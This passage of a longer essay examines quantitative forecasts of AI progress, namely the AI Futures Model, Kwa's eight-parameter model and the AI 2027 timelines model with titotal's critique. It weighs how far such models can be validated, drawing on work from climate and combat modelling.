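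With the median values of Lifland's parameters, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before and there is no taste-only singularity. But b is below one in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% it is 0.7 or lower, about as aggressive as the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months when b is 0.7 and about 45 months when it is 1.2. At 0.7, any number of doublings would fit into 20 months if nothing else slowed progress.

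The full model includes some of the real limits on progress, such as a ceiling on how much better AI can become. It also includes growth in computing power, which lets AI keep improving when b is above one. In August 2026 the project added the time it takes to train a new AI system before a better algorithm can be of use, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Fast takeoffs are also more common in runs where AI arrives early. Among runs that reach superhuman coding in 2027, 35% have a b below the *AI 2027* level, twice the share in all runs. Kokotajlo is not sure this connection is right, and suggests a late arrival might bring an extremely fast takeoff because the world would have built up so many chips by then.

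Lifland's December 2025 forecast also differs from the model's output. It puts the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder at 60%, up from the model's 43%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. It therefore helps to check whether a probability quoted from the project is the model's or Lifland's.

### Kwa's model in full

The eight-parameter model that METR's Kwa built in February 2026 leaves out time horizons altogether. It has two equations. The first describes how software improves:

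S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

The second describes how much of AI research and development AI can do:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

| Symbol | Meaning | Values Kwa used |
|---|---|---|
| S | Efficiency of the software (S′ is the rate at which it rises) | Rising fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| f | Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
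| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |
| α | How much research output responds to labour | 12% to 35% of the sum of α and ζ |
| ζ | How much research output responds to computing power | The rest of that sum, which is 0.8 to 1 |
| β | How fast software gets harder to improve | 0.3 to 1 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |
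| v | How readily effective compute turns into automation | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

In the first equation, L ÷ (1 − f) is human labour concentrated on the tasks that AI cannot do. Once AI can do 99% of tasks, this term is 100 times L. But the term is raised to the power α, which is about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges, so the hundredfold increase raises research output only 2.6-fold. Five years of computing power growing 2.6-fold a year raises research output 27-fold. In this model automation helps, but growth in computing power contributes much more.

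The last term represents diminishing returns. Once software is 1,000 times as efficient, maintaining the same yearly growth rate takes eight times the original research output if β is 0.3, and 1,000 times if β is 1. Each doubling of total research doubles software efficiency 1/β times. Davidson's best guess of 1.25 for the returns to software research therefore corresponds to a β of 0.8, towards the pessimistic end of Kwa's range.

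If effective compute keeps growing at its early 2026 rate of thirteenfold a year, the second equation gives dates that anyone can check with a calculator. The natural log of effective compute must rise by 4.6/v to go from 50% to 99% automation, and by 5.7/v to go from 25% to 99%.

| Speed of automation | AI could do 25% of tasks in January 2026 | AI could do 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (1/v = 1.5) | 99% in spring 2029 | 99% in autumn 2028 |
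| Slow (1/v = 4.2) | 99% in spring 2035 | 99% in mid-2033 |

Changing the speed of automation moves the date by five to six years, while changing the starting point moves it by less than two. Kwa's full simulation, in which growth varies over time, gives a median of late 2032 for 99% automation, though another part of the note gives mid-2032. In most runs, software becomes at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035.

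Kwa makes three deliberately cautious assumptions: that capability never grows faster than exponentially unless labour or computing power does, that AI never takes over the last few tasks, and that doing more of the automated tasks cannot make up for the ones that still need people. The AI Futures Model relaxes all three.

Kwa multiplies labour by computing power, which makes modelled progress faster. With unlimited chips, research could then go infinitely fast however few people did it, which Lifland finds implausible. Kwa replies that the choice has little effect on the results because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10-fold to 100-fold during the period in question.

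Because of its cautious assumptions, the model cannot produce an explosion driven by software alone. When AI does nearly all the tasks, doubling software efficiency multiplies research output by 2 to the power v × α. Keeping the growth rate steady requires research output to grow by a factor of 2 to the power β, so growth accelerates only if v × α is larger than β. In Kwa's ranges, v × α is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so no run can meet this condition. In the AI Futures Model, 38% of runs have a taste-only singularity. The disagreement is mostly about whether to model research taste as a separate skill that can go far beyond the human level, and varying Kwa's parameters cannot settle it.

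### What moves Kwa's date, and the claim about 2036

Kwa's sensitivity analysis fixes one parameter at a chosen value, draws the others at random, and computes the median year of 99% automation. High values of β (the diminishing returns to software work) and 1/v (how slowly capability turns into automation) delay that year the most. The other parameters have modest effects.

Kwa explains that the balance between labour and computing power matters little because both are growing quickly. However, the analysis covers only weights on labour of up to 35%. Tadepalli's formula for software progress gives labour a weight of 55%. At that weight, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output nearly thirteenfold, compared with 2.6-fold in the middle of Kwa's ranges.

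From this and other variations on the AI Futures Model, Kwa concludes that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa's evidence is that the median is still 2034 with β as high as 0.9, and that 1/v has to exceed 3.6 to push the date into 2036. When 1/v is 3.6, effective compute must rise 37-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. Kwa infers that only a high β and a high 1/v together would give a date after 2036.

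The claim is stronger than this evidence. Kwa's own range includes values of 1/v above 3.6, and about one draw in ten is that high if the distribution peaks in the middle. Kwa also mentions that a colleague, David Rein, would start the range at 2.1 instead of 1.5, which would make slow automation more likely. The model also doesn't include superhuman researchers. It stops when AI can do 99% of the work, and Kwa expects superhuman taste to matter mainly after that point.

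Much also depends on what counts as "reasonable" and as a "wall". The AI Futures Model gives 2049 for the Automated Coder at one setting of its most sensitive parameter, and Kwa responds by distrusting the parameter. That is a defensible judgement, but it excludes a late date for reasons unrelated to the eight-parameter model. Kwa describes a wall as something like slower growth in computing power and staff around 2030, no breakthroughs in how AI systems work, and companies finding nothing new worth spending on. Someone who expects AI after 2036 probably expects something like this, and could still accept all of Kwa's equations.

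The claim still has some force, because to get a late date from this kind of model, a sceptic has to say which input slows down and why. Saying that AI can't fully replace researchers isn't enough, because Kwa already assumes that.

### Uplift, revenue or time horizon

In February Kwa suggested that estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, could give more precise timelines than time horizons do. The AI Futures Project made a similar change in August 2026, and Lifland and colleagues gave two reasons for it. The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how much the horizon trend should bend upwards, which leads to very different dates.

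The new version can set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder in three ways. The modeller can choose a time horizon, as before, or choose how much the leading AI company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. In the second case, the model estimates the capability that would bring in that much revenue, based on the relationship so far, in which revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold revenue growth every year, but the modellers expected revenue growth to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold.

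The modeller can use coding uplift to estimate the capability required for the Automated Coder, instead of choosing it. The model has a curve for how much of the coding work AI can do at each level of capability. Today's uplift fixes one point on the curve, and how fast uplift is growing fixes its shape. The modeller can then read the required level off the curve.

Uplift gets the most weight in the project's forecasts, partly because it is clearer what level of uplift would mark the arrival of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo guessed that AI would be speeding up coding about 20-fold at that point, and the full model gives about 32-fold. These estimates are less than one doubling apart, while horizons of one month and a hundred years are ten doublings apart.

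Nobody has measured the present value of uplift well. Anthropic's employees reported an average of about fourfold in April 2026, while METR found between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold in a study but warned that these figures were probably too low. Time horizons are easier to measure. Revenue is easier still, but it also depends on factors such as profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

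Uplift also lets us compare the two models. In Kwa's equations, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially whenever effective compute does, and the AI Futures Project expects the same pattern until AI gets close to full automation. At thirteenfold growth in effective compute, Kwa's range for v implies that this quantity doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was five months. The comparison is rough because Kwa's figure covers all AI research and Kokotajlo's covers only coding, but if Kokotajlo was right, progress matched the fastest rate in Kwa's range.

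### Estimates of current acceleration

In November 2026 the modellers got a new kind of evidence from METR, which had studied Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into the 1.7-fold speed-up to which their model had assigned such a low probability. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

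Speeding up progress 1.7-fold requires more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips. With Tadepalli's weight of 0.55 on labour, AI would have to multiply research labour 2.6-fold.

The estimate is also surprising under Kwa's model. Even with the largest α in Kwa's ranges, a 1.7-fold speed-up means that AI was already doing about 78% of research tasks. A run reaches that share by early November only if it starts near 50% in January and automates at almost the fastest rate allowed. Either METR's estimate is too high, or Kwa's ranges were too cautious.

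Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their own model that matched the new estimate, and they also extrapolated several simpler trends. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave a superhuman AI researcher between July and September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research was automated gave late 2027. None of these three includes further acceleration from automation, which could bring the dates forward, but staff may also overstate how much AI helps them.

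A correct date for the superhuman researcher would still leave the rest of the takeoff uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from automated AI research to AI that matches top experts in nearly every field as one more research milestone. People who expect a long wait usually dispute this, for instance because they think AI would need data from other fields that more research at an AI company cannot supply. No run of the model includes such an obstacle, so selecting the runs that fit the latest evidence cannot show whether one exists.

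## Checking whether a model can be trusted to predict

Keeping only the runs that match the latest evidence guarantees a match, so the match cannot count as a test of the model. Validation means comparing a model's output with observations that its makers did not use to build it. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, call this fairly straightforward when a model rests on settled theory and reliable data. Models of AI progress have neither, and models of battles, climates and underground water often have the same problem. People in those fields have argued for decades about what such models can prove.

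### Why a good fit proves little

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because something outside the model can always interfere. At the time, American agencies were using computer models of this kind to judge whether nuclear waste sites would stay safe, and they wanted the models "verified". Oreskes and colleagues give the example of a writer who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the writer is away because their mother has died. The promise was sincere but didn't allow for such an event. Similarly, if a model forecasts that AI will automate coding in 2029, a war or a new law could delay the date without making any of the model's equations wrong.

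Reproducing past data doesn't prove that a model is right, because a quite different model may reproduce the same data. Two errors inside one model can also cancel each other out, often without anyone being able to tell.

Some modellers try to guard against this by adjusting the model to fit the first part of their data, then checking how well it matches the rest. Oreskes and colleagues observed that the match was usually poor, and that modellers then adjusted the model again, which left no separate data for testing it. Researchers who checked five groundwater forecasts years later found that none had been accurate. Such forecasts usually failed because the modellers had misunderstood the site or because conditions had changed. Several of the models had also relied on records too short to show the normal range of conditions. METR's original time-horizon trend, the basis of several AI forecasts,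 had 11 data points.

In their view, a model still becomes more probable as it matches more observations, especially more varied ones, but it never becomes certain. They think models are most useful for showing where better measurements would help and for challenging what modellers already believe.

Larger models are harder to check, which Oreskes calls the complexity paradox in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*. Adding every process that seems to matter makes a model more realistic, but each one adds a parameter to estimate and makes it harder to tell whether a successful test means anything. Kwa's small model is easier to examine than the AI Futures Model, but it leaves out research taste, and modellers can't determine from the paradox which of the two to prefer.

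### What a system must be like before anyone can test a model of it

Hodges and Dewar's *Is it you or your model talking?* gives four conditions a situation must meet before anyone can validate a model of it. People must be able to observe and measure the situation. Its structure must stay the same over time, and it must also stay the same when conditions outside the model change. Finally, there must be enough data to test the model's predictions repeatedly.

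The tides meet all of these conditions. AI progress meets the first in part, because outsiders can estimate computing power reasonably well but nobody has a good measurement of how much AI speeds up programmers. It fails the condition about structure, because the modellers' main claim is that research will work differently once AI does most of it. Export controls and chip shortages can change the pace from outside the model. Predictions of a milestone such as the Automated Coder can't be tested repeatedly, because it arrives only once.

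In February 2026, METR's Kwa wanted to test the eight-parameter model by starting it at an earlier date and comparing its output with what then happened, but concluded that this was probably not feasible. The main effect in the model is the automation of AI research, and AI had automated very little of that research before 2025. Running the model from 2020 to 2024 would therefore mostly test whether computing power and software had grown as assumed. Sarma and colleagues likewise found that the compute-based models lack independent stress tests.

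A model that cannot pass such tests may still be useful. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, described the main combat models as almost entirely unvalidated and thought most never would be validated, but set out six legitimate uses for them. For exploratory studies, RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) recommends checking the research strategy instead of the model. This includes checking the choice of models in the ensemble and how the researchers sample from it.

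### Forecasts like weather and forecasts like climate

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) offers a more practical way to sort forecasts, into weather-like and climate-like tasks. A weather model produces a new forecast every six hours, perhaps for five years, so its makers soon know how often it is right and how far ahead they can rely on it. Someone forecasting the climate of 2100 gets one attempt and will have replaced the model long before the outcome is known. Models of AI progress do some of both. Anyone can score a forecast of next quarter's time horizons within months, but predicting the date of superintelligence is a climate-like task.

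For weather-like tasks, they recommend testing the model repeatedly on data it has not seen. For climate-like tasks, they recommend that experts judge how far the model is likely to differ from the world and state that judgment openly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013. Its models gave a 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the panel judged that the real temperature had only about a two in three chance of falling inside that range.

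AI forecasters adjust their models' results too. In December 2025 the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's settings, gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages, and moved the date by which the chance reaches 90% from 2062 to 2085. In August 2026 Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Halstead's correction is less than half the size of the climate panel's, although climate models rest on physics and many of the AI model's inputs are guesses. Both forecasters moved their dates later, but most of the evidence since then has favoured earlier dates. Forecasters can probably judge that a range should be wider more reliably than they can judge which way to move its median.

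The climate panel lowered the odds on its models' range, which left room for what Thompson and Smith call a Big Surprise, an event that no run of the models could have produced. People have to use their own judgement to make that allowance, because a model gives no probability to something it cannot produce. Many central banks used economic models without a financial sector, so those models could not produce a banking collapse like that of 2007 and 2008. The AI Futures Model has a comparable gap. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so no run shows AI companies running out of useful data while their algorithms keep improving. Lifland's later median partly allows for that possibility.

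### The AI 2027 timelines model

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 illustrates these problems. It estimated when companies would have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI as productive as a leading company's whole coding staff would be if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. An outsider publicly criticized the model in detail, and its developers then rebuilt it.

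The simpler of its two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every four and a half months. The forecasters gave roughly a 40% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, and another 40% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The model then shortened the forecast timeline further to account for AI's help with research. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while a co-author thought a month and a half would be enough.

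titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the published code. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist, whose main target was the curve with shrinking doubling times. With these settings, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. A Reddit user checked this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for the superhuman coder was then 2035, but the single most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

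The starting point matters so little because growing from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which use up 44 of the 45 months. The curve goes from 15 minutes to infinity in the last month. The shrinking doubling time also makes the disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs have less effect on the forecast. Counting only working hours, a ten-year horizon is about 80 times as long as one of a month and a half. Reaching the longer horizon takes less than eight more months on this curve, compared with 28 if the doubling time were constant.

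A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, as titotal accepts, but only if there is good reason to choose it. The forecasters who built the model argued that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones. That agrees with the 10% figure, because each step is about six doublings and 0.9⁶ is 0.53. titotal doubted that this applied to language models, which learn from examples and have seen far fewer examples of year-long projects. The forecasters had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training, but they dropped this argument after titotal pointed out that it would make progress look faster than it was.

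The model also fitted the past badly. titotal applied its formula for how much AI speeds up research to earlier years and found that it implied AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30% over that period. Once titotal included the formula's speedup, the main curves missed many of METR's earlier results.

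A better fit would not have solved the problem. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data, and both fitted almost equally well. One was the shrinking-doublings curve with new parameter values, and its horizon became infinite by 2030. The other also grew faster than exponentially, but it gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it:

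| Story | Horizon of a month and a half | Horizon of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, with one forecaster's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Fast growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Average growth since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth stops at ten hours | never | never |

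titotal endorsed none of these, and nobody could choose between them from the data available in mid-2025. Eighteen months later it is possible to choose a little. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still expected the Automated Coder, a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder, to be some way off. That is strong evidence against the story with the fastest growth, and the *AI 2027* curve has nearly run out of time as well. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is almost the same as the 3.5 months it measured for 2024–25, and about half the seven-month average since 2019. This favours the third row of the table over the fifth. By the *AI 2027* formula, the doubling time should have fallen to about 2.6 months by November 2026, even without any help from AI. These comparisons are rough, because METR's latest figure comes from new tasks and the model used the 80% horizon. The last row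 is hard to rule out, since titotal chose ten hours arbitrarily and growth could stop at a higher level.

### The reply, and the rebuilt model

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model, and that they should have explained some of their methods better. For instance, the second and preferred method was supposed to start by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the code ignored the curve and used the forecasters' own dates. Lifland defended adjusting the dates by judgement but accepted that readers should have been told.

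They did not accept that the forecast was worthless. They thought it was better to estimate an important factor without data than to leave it out, and that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be above 10% even if the horizon trend did not bend upwards. They also called their model the "least bad" timelines model and challenged others to build a better one. At first they expected the critique to have little effect on their median, but they later added that the effect might be significant.

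The argument about missing data is reasonable, because leaving AI's help with research out of a model amounts to setting it to zero. The "least bad" argument is weaker. Thompson and Smith think it makes no sense to use a misleading forecast just because it is the best available, and that forecasters should sometimes tell people to decide on other grounds. titotal drew a similar conclusion, offered no rival model, and advised people to make plans that would still work if they were badly wrong about AI.

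Many readers also misunderstood what the model was for. The team set the date in the *AI 2027* story from Kokotajlo's median at the time, worked on the story and the model in parallel, and used the model mostly as a check. The model got perhaps a twentieth of the effort that went into the story, and none of its reviewers raised titotal's objections. Oreskes and colleagues advise scientists to be suspicious when asked to use a model to confirm a result chosen in advance. That warning applies only partly to *AI 2027*, because the modelling helped move Kokotajlo's median to 2028, and the team says it would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

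The AI Futures Model replaced the old model in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings, the date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group estimated how much each change had contributed:

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help with research before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| The leading company's chips and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
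| Research needs chips for experiments as well as labour | about 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for how time horizons grow | about 1 year |

The largest item came mostly from correcting mistakes. The old model had unintentionally assumed that software does not get harder to improve, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before full automation. Only about seven months of the five-year delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Some of the slower growth in chips and staff may also reflect new data, but the group says that changes to the model moved its views more than new evidence did. Anyone who compared only the two dates could easily have concluded that AI progress had slowed sharply.

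The size of the change also depends on which old result the new one is compared with. With a constant doubling time, the old model gave September 2028, so the new date was just over three years later.

The evidence then shifted toward earlier dates, and by November 2026 Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, which should arrive after the superhuman coder, in 2027. If they are right, the faulty model of April 2025 will have been closer than the corrected one. This could happen if its exaggerated estimate of AI's help made up for another error in both versions, the kind of cancelling error that Oreskes and colleagues described. Being closer for that reason would not justify restoring the bug.

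### Track records

Modellers can test parts of their models by comparing the assumed growth in computing power with chip purchases, and the assumed growth in time horizons with METR's results. Oreskes, who is sceptical of long-range prediction, thinks it is fair to evaluate a model on its short-range output. The problem that Kwa described also shrinks as AI does more of the research. If AI companies let outsiders measure how much AI helps with research, a modeller could soon fit a model to data from 2025 and 2026 and check it against 2027.

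A timelines model can be accurate in the parts that can be tested and still predict the wrong date. For example, it may get the growth in computing power right, but the date also depends on how much computing power human-level AI needs, which nobody can observe until such an AI exists.

Supporters of compute-based forecasting point to its record, which the AI Futures Project calls surprisingly good. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used estimates of the brain's computation to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, an unusual view then but close to what many forecasters expect now. However, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the same kind of reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Cotra's much more careful version gave 2050. The method has therefore produced dates forty years apart. The predictions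 that look best today do so because they agree with other forecasts, and nobody can score them yet because human-level AI hasn't arrived.

The *AI 2027* story has a more useful record, because it made dozens of dated claims that people can check. In August 2026 its authors judged that the world was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's pace, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. They thought the part about early 2026, on AI taking over coding, had held up very well, but the part about mid-2026 had not. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI companies' work into one national project, and American companies were not yet as secure as the story described. The public also paid less attention to AI than they had expected, at least in the survey they used.

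Checking forecasts this way is good practice, and few forecasters do it. But the authors scored their own predictions, leaving out some older ones and one they lacked the data to score. The score also covers only the period in which the story mostly continued existing trends. The disputed part begins once AI can do all the coding. Progress at 75% of the story's pace until then doesn't show that the takeoff will also happen at 75% speed.

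### When models agree

Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. But each method only sets the effective compute requirement, and all three use the same model for the rest of the forecast. If that model is wrong about how fast chips or software will improve, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

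Each date also depends on a guess that could easily have been different. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus one) was doubling every five months, and that uplift would be 20-fold when the Automated Coder arrived. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date in spring 2028. Starting from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would have given autumn 2027, and starting from METR's lowest figure of 1.04-fold would have given spring 2030. Kokotajlo chose the inputs before seeing the dates, but Lifland looked at the results of a simplified uplift calculation before choosing the uplift inputs.

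In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined when agreement among models is evidence that they are right. If at least one model in a group is probably right about something, and they all agree on it, then they are probably all right about it. Agreement should also raise confidence if the models would be unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. Parker found that neither argument worked for the climate models of the time. Both arguments are weaker for the three AI methods. Nobody has shown that any of them is right, and they share most of their equations, so they could easily agree on a wrong date. Thompson and Smith add that it is unclear why the spread of results from several imperfect models should be treated as real probabilities.

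Kwa found that the eight-parameter model reached conclusions similar to those of the AI Futures Model. But Kwa based the small model on the large one and took many parameter values from existing forecasts. Their agreement shows that a simpler version of the same argument leads to similar conclusions, but it is little evidence that the argument is right.

Agreement between two methods means more when they have less in common. One simple method extends the growth in AI companies' revenue and uses no estimate of effective compute. In late 2025 the leading companies were earning about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. At that rate their revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. That is fairly close to the December 2025 model's date for the superhuman coder, and the two methods share few equations. But the revenue method assumes that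 one of the fastest growth rates in business history will continue for six more years, and the group points out that earlier technology booms all levelled off.

### A break in the pretraining trend

Models can also agree and still all be wrong because they leave out the same change, and something like this may have happened in 2026. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its errors with a number called the loss. Under the standard scaling laws, loss falls smoothly as computing power grows, but each improvement takes a larger increase in computing power than the last. Forecasters would therefore expect progress in pretraining to slow unless companies bought chips faster or found better algorithms.

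On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports its models' loss on the company's own code over several years. From these figures, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025.

A modeller can't easily account for this by changing one input. If loss still depended on effective compute as it used to, a year at the new pace would need at least as much growth in effective compute as seven years at the old one, which at thirteenfold a year is a factor of about 60 million. No company's chips or algorithms improved by anything like that in 2026. More likely, the relationship between loss and effective compute has changed, and if so, the structure that Hodges and Dewar wanted to stay constant has not.

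METR's time horizons have not sped up to match, and are still doubling at about their 2024–25 pace. This may be because the best new pretraining has not yet reached the models that METR tested, or because a lower loss on OpenAI's code does not help much with long tasks. The first explanation would bring forecast dates forward within months, while the second would barely move them.

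## Setting up an exploratory study

Before running a model in an exploratory study, researchers need to decide what kind of claim it has to support. Hodges called a model "bad" if data contradict it, if some part is grossly implausible, or if nobody has the data to judge it. Most models of AI progress are bad in the last sense. Hodges found six uses for bad models. Four are practical: organising data, controlling an automatic system whose results people can measure directly, selling an idea, and training people. An exploratory study relies on the other two, arguing from unfavourable assumptions and suggesting ideas to check by other means.

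### Claims an untested model can support

One run with plausible assumptions can show that an outcome is possible. Showing that a conclusion holds under all plausible assumptions is much harder, because a single plausible run can refute it. Bankes described exploratory modelling as a search for conclusions that are true in every plausible model. Nobody can run every plausible model, so a good way to test a conclusion is to search for a plausible run that contradicts it.

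An argument from unfavourable assumptions, also called an *a fortiori* argument, needs fewer runs. Hodges gave an example from the US Air Force, whose standard models made failures of aircraft parts more predictable than decades of data showed them to be. If a supply system that reacts quickly to failures beats one that relies on predicting them even in such a model, its advantage should be larger in reality, where failures are harder to predict. The argument requires that the quick system does better in the model, that real failures are less predictable than modelled ones, and that this difference favours the quick system. Hodges warned against using the model to check the last point unless the model's only fault is uncertain parameter values.

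A safety team could argue in the same way for starting work on a safeguard now. It would assume the slowest growth in AI's abilities that anyone seriously defends, show that the Automated Coder still arrives before the team could finish, and then show that realistic changes to the assumptions only make it arrive earlier. The small model that Kwa published at METR, with its deliberately cautious assumptions, comes close to this. But Kwa's choice to multiply labour by computing power speeds up the modelled progress, so real progress could still be slower.

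A model can also suggest a hypothesis that nobody had thought of, but the evidence for it has to come from somewhere else. Hodges illustrated this by imagining a 15-year-old nephew who writes invented numbers into blank briefing charts. Researchers throw away the charts that make no sense and look for explanations of the rest. Logically, they would be in the same position if a combat model had produced the numbers. Davidson's model suggests a hypothesis of this sort, that a narrower gap between useful AI and full automation delays full automation. This follows from the equations, but believing it about the world requires separate evidence, such as measurements of how much today's AI speeds up research.

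### Bounds on AI timelines

Setting a bound means arguing that something is unlikely to happen before or after a given year, without estimating the most likely year. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, recommended using Cotra's model for this. Karnofsky accepted most criticisms of the model. The model treats computing power as the only major obstacle, and it assumes that someone will train AI by brute-force trial and error on the hardest tasks, which Karnofsky thought almost certainly would not happen. Karnofsky still found the model useful for judging which views were hard to defend about transformative AI, meaning AI that can automate enough of science and technology to change the world.

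| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Views Karnofsky could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

According to the model, by 2060 somebody could afford to train an AI ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once, and by 2100 somebody could afford as much computation as all the animals in history have performed. The rest of the argument is informal. Karnofsky thought researchers would probably solve the other problems, such as finding training data for difficult tasks, in those forty or eighty years. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he calls the model a tool for informing views about timelines, not a complete forecast.

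Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's central date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and that most estimates now run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The bound on late dates has therefore held up better than the central date. The 50% limit for 2036 has aged badly, although nobody can score it yet. Cotra's larger estimates give an amount of computation that would probably be enough. If that amount is affordable by 2060, that is a reason to expect AI by then but a poor reason to rule out an earlier date, because someone may find a method that needs less computation. Karnofsky acknowledged that a breakthrough in algorithms could provide one, but saw no particular reason to expect such a breakthrough within fifteen years.

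### Outcomes, uncertainties, actions and relationships

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed a way to describe a study in four parts: the uncertainties outside the decision maker's control (X); the levers, or available actions (L); the relationships that link actions and uncertainties to results (R); and the measures used to judge the results (M). The table fills in these parts for a safety team that wants its safeguards ready before the Automated Coder arrives.

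| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| X, uncertainties | How much AI speeds up coding today, how fast that is changing, and how large the speed-up will be when the Automated Coder arrives |
| L, levers | When to start building safeguards, and how thorough to make them |
| R, relationships | The equation that turns the three uncertainties into a date |
| M, measures | Months until the Automated Coder, and whether the safeguards are ready by then |

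The easiest place to start is with the measures and the actions. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how to prepare for a range of possible futures, which shifts attention away from the accuracy of a predicted date. A team that needs time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence should measure how long takeoff lasts as well as when it starts.

Whether something is an uncertainty or a lever depends on who is deciding. The growth of computing power is an uncertainty for the safety team, but a government that can restrict chip sales has some control over it. In a study for that government, the relationships must include the effect of its restrictions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added training time to its model, which also lets users explore what happens if a policy reduces the computing power available. The project also clarified that its forecasts assume AI companies go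 as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone using the model to study a deliberate slowdown has to add it.

The model should be no larger than the question requires. Bankes advised starting with a small, coarse model, finding out which parts matter to the decision, and adding detail only there. The AI Futures Project has a three-parameter version of its uplift method that gives similar results to the full model, so a team interested only in the Automated Coder could start with the small version. A team studying takeoff would need the full model, because the small one stops at the Automated Coder.

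### Choosing ranges

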